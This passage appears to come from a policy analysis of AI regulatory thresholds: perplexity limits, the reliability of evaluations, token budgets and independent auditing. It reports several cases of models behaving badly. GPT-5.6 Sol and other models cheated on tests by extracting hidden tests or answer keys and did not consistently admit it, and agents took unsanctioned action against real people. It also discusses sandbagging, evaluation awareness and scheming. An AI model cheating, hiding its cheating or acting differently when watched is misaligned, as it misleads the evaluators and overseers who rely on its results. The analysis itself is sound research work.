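A model's log-perplexity is lower when it predicts text better. If the model always gives the right token a probability of 25%, its log-perplexity is about 1.39. At 50% it is about 0.69, which is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

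Log-perplexity is another name for loss, the second link in Heim and Koessler's chain, so using it avoids the objection about algorithms. If a new method produces an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, the FLOP total falls tenfold but the perplexity stays the same. However, before training, a developer can only forecast perplexity. OpenAI's proposal also uses perplexity for a weightier decision, because reaching the limit would mean stopping, whereas crossing a compute trigger means more scrutiny.

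In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to using loss alone as a limit, mainly because it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his comparison of four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

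Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

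Even when developers report perplexity honestly, their figures can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models have the same total error of 20 on a passage, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their average errors per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set.

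Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. A compute trigger that counts later training, as the EU's and California's do, gives companies less reason to do so.

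Larsen and colleagues share some of these concerns. They think later training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, then catch up very quickly if it were lifted. They would still support a perplexity limit with a reasonable independent referee, because it would give people more time and companies could tighten the standard later. Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three would require capability evaluations or measurements inside the company, which are much harder to get right than a count of FLOP.

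## Whether capability evaluations are reliable enough to carry legal duties

If a law ties duties to test results, a company that dislikes its result will eventually challenge it in court. *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) raised this prospect and argued that evaluations could not yet withstand legal scrutiny. The paper came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and was therefore criticizing its own field.

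Much of the evidence concerns small changes in how testers present a question. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that subtle formatting changes shifted the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic reported shifts of about 5 points from changes as minor as labeling the answers (1) instead of (A), or adding a space. The 76-point swing is extreme, but even 5 points matters when a score decides a legal duty. With a pass mark of 60%, a model might fail with 58% in one layout and pass with 63% in another.

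The choice of prompting technique also changed which model scored higher. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using a new prompting technique. When each model answered every question 32 times and its most common answer was counted, GPT-4 scored higher. A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because a better prompt might have raised it.

Apollo Research compared AI evaluation with aviation. In a nascent field, like flying in the early 1900s, researchers are still exploring and have few agreed standards. In a maturing field, like aviation from about 1920 to 1950, people informally agree on good practice, but not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. A mature field, like aviation after about 1960, has formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence and clear consequences for each result. Apollo called such a field "ready for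 law" and thought it should be able to answer these questions:

- What exactly does the test measure?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
- Do the results hold under different conditions?
- Does repeating the test give the same result?
- Can testers give a statistical guarantee, such as a risk below 1 in 10,000 in normal use?
- How well do results for today's models predict those for future ones?

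Apollo wanted researchers to improve evaluations until they could answer these questions. It did not propose compute triggers as a substitute.

Some evaluation researchers thought Apollo had overlooked older work. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported Apollo's aim but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel." Psychologists have studied Apollo's first question for decades as construct validity, and *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it from 1955. But *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) identifies several difficulties in applying approaches inspired by cognitive science to general-purpose AI.

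By 2026, the field still had trouble answering Apollo's questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 of which were poor at distinguishing the leading models. These figures cover benchmarks in general, and specialist tests of dangerous abilities may be better. But government testers have had similar problems. After a joint exercise with other countries' institutes in 2025, UK AISI repeated a warning from earlier rounds that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes."

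### Weak elicitation

Evaluations can underestimate or overestimate a model's capabilities. If elicitation is weak, a dangerous model may score too low to trigger safeguards. Successful cheating inflates a model's score, so its developer may have to pay for safeguards that the model doesn't need.

Testers can also underestimate a model's capabilities by limiting how many tokens it can use per task. UK AISI raised this limit in *More compute, more capability*. For about 8% of its short hacking exercises, models succeeded only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated 20-hour network attack, with a budget below 30 million.

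UK AISI also measured how the token budget affects models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For an 80% chance of success on hacking tasks, the leading models' horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a law set its threshold at 8 hours, whether its duties applied to these models would depend on the token budget used in the evaluation.

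A limit on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens to do what takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A low limit also hides more of newer models' ability, because they gain more from a bigger budget. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking and programming.

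UK AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to work out the smallest budget that gives an informative result. METR (2026) similarly argued in a July note that testers can report a score alone if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify a budget, and regulators would have to raise it as tokens became cheaper and attackers could afford more.

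Thorough elicitation can be dangerous. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents with open internet access and no developer filters took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in late July 2026, and the institute stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 40-hour threshold

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Testers estimate it by giving a model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate. If a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks, a typical curve crosses 50% at about nine hours.

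GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 40-hour threshold |
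|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure | Above |

If a law required extra security for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, the requirement would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method. It would apply if METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, even though the model's behavior would be the same.

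Requiring statistical confidence wouldn't settle the matter. If the regulator had to show the horizon was above 40 hours, it would fail under either of the first two methods, because both intervals extend well below 40. If OpenAI instead had to show the horizon was below 40 hours, it would be right on the limit under the first method and fail under the second.

There is a case for scoring attempts in which a model cheats as failures, discarding them, or counting them as successes. Scoring them as failures reflects that the model hasn't shown it can do the task, but it might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Discarding them avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes seems the least reasonable option for a test of programming, but in a test of hacking, breaking into the grading system is some evidence of skill.

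METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgment may well be right, but a regulator would have trouble defending it in court as the application of a numerical threshold.

### Cheating in other evaluations

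UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the test software for the answer. The institute found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. Its figures are minimums because the AI monitor it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

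Testers can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. When UK AISI asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Cheating on a test can require the ability the test is meant to measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Its answers were not valid evidence that it could solve the questions, but finding the key took considerable research skill.

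A model's success on a capability evaluation is stronger evidence than its failure. Reviewers can check a success for cheating by reading the record of what the model did. A failure may be due to weak elicitation, and reviewers can't tell from the record whether the model would have succeeded with more tokens or a better prompt. A law that imposes duties because a model has demonstrated an ability therefore rests on firmer evidence than one that exempts a model because it failed a test.

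### Tests of ability and tests of behavior

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, causes different problems for tests of ability and tests of behavior. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. On a test of behavior, it might act more cooperatively or honestly than it would in normal use.

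A model that solves a hard problem has the necessary skill, whether or not it recognized that it was being tested. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If awareness of the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model would scheme 25% of the time in real use.

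Anthropic found signs that evaluation awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its behavioral audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Most company thresholds and the US government's classified cyber tests concern what a model can do, so this evidence is more of a problem for laws that depend on how a model behaves.

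### Making tests more reliable

Manual review can correct scores that cheating has inflated. UK AISI reviews the records for all its published capability evaluations and, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated without the institute noticing. But review takes time, and UK AISI warns that its methods may become less effective as models improve. Review also doesn't fix weak elicitation. Testers who catch cheating still have to decide how to score it, as METR's evaluation shows, so a law would need to specify the scoring method in advance.

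Regulators could allow for underestimates by starting the duties well below the level of ability they consider dangerous, much as Google DeepMind does with its alert levels. If the dangerous level were 40 hours and the duties started at 10, they would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol whichever scoring method was used, since METR's lowest estimate for it is 11.3 hours. But the duties would also cover some models that really were far from dangerous.

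The right margin is also hard to choose. In AISI's tests, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's time horizon sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. At the frontier, the increase was sevenfold. Since newer models gain more from extra tokens, a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

Deeper access for outside testers would help with sandbagging and evaluation awareness. O'Brien recommends giving them more time, information about training data, the developer's own test results and access to the model's internal activity. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for such access when testing for behavior, such as deception, that could lead to loss of control. Outside testers can also use different methods from the developer's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this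 as a way to see whether conclusions about safety still hold, which would help to answer Apollo's question about different conditions. But even after OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, as well as the model's raw reasoning, METR couldn't produce a robust estimate.

In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* called for outsiders to examine how a model develops during training. These outsiders could test intermediate versions, inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Signs of scheming might appear partway through training and become impossible to detect in the finished model.

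These assessments would address hidden behavior, but they wouldn't make a hacking score more accurate. They could run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release, but outsiders would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research admits that nobody knows exactly how to test for scheming, because researchers have not yet seen it emerge in the wild.

### Outside auditors

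Better tests would not make testers independent of the developers they evaluate. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had used confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

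*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with deep access to companies' non-public information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI, and their findings would expire when important facts changed. Such an audit might have caught Anthropic's failure to run its biological-weapons classifiers on contractor traffic, which a test of the model alone could not have revealed.

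Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Level 1 matches the best current practice, while level 2 gives auditors more access and makes them less dependent on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and would stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

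Audits would mainly address conflicts of interest and selective reporting. They could also reveal weak elicitation if auditors were free to choose their own tests. If auditors only confirmed that a company had followed its own procedure, a badly designed test would still give a misleading result.

On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This promise builds on voluntary commitments that the White House published on 29 September, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

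The auditors that the White House says AI labs will hire could check whether companies keep their promises, but the announcement gives them no agreed way to measure dangerous abilities. The planned controls concern behavior, such as models accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
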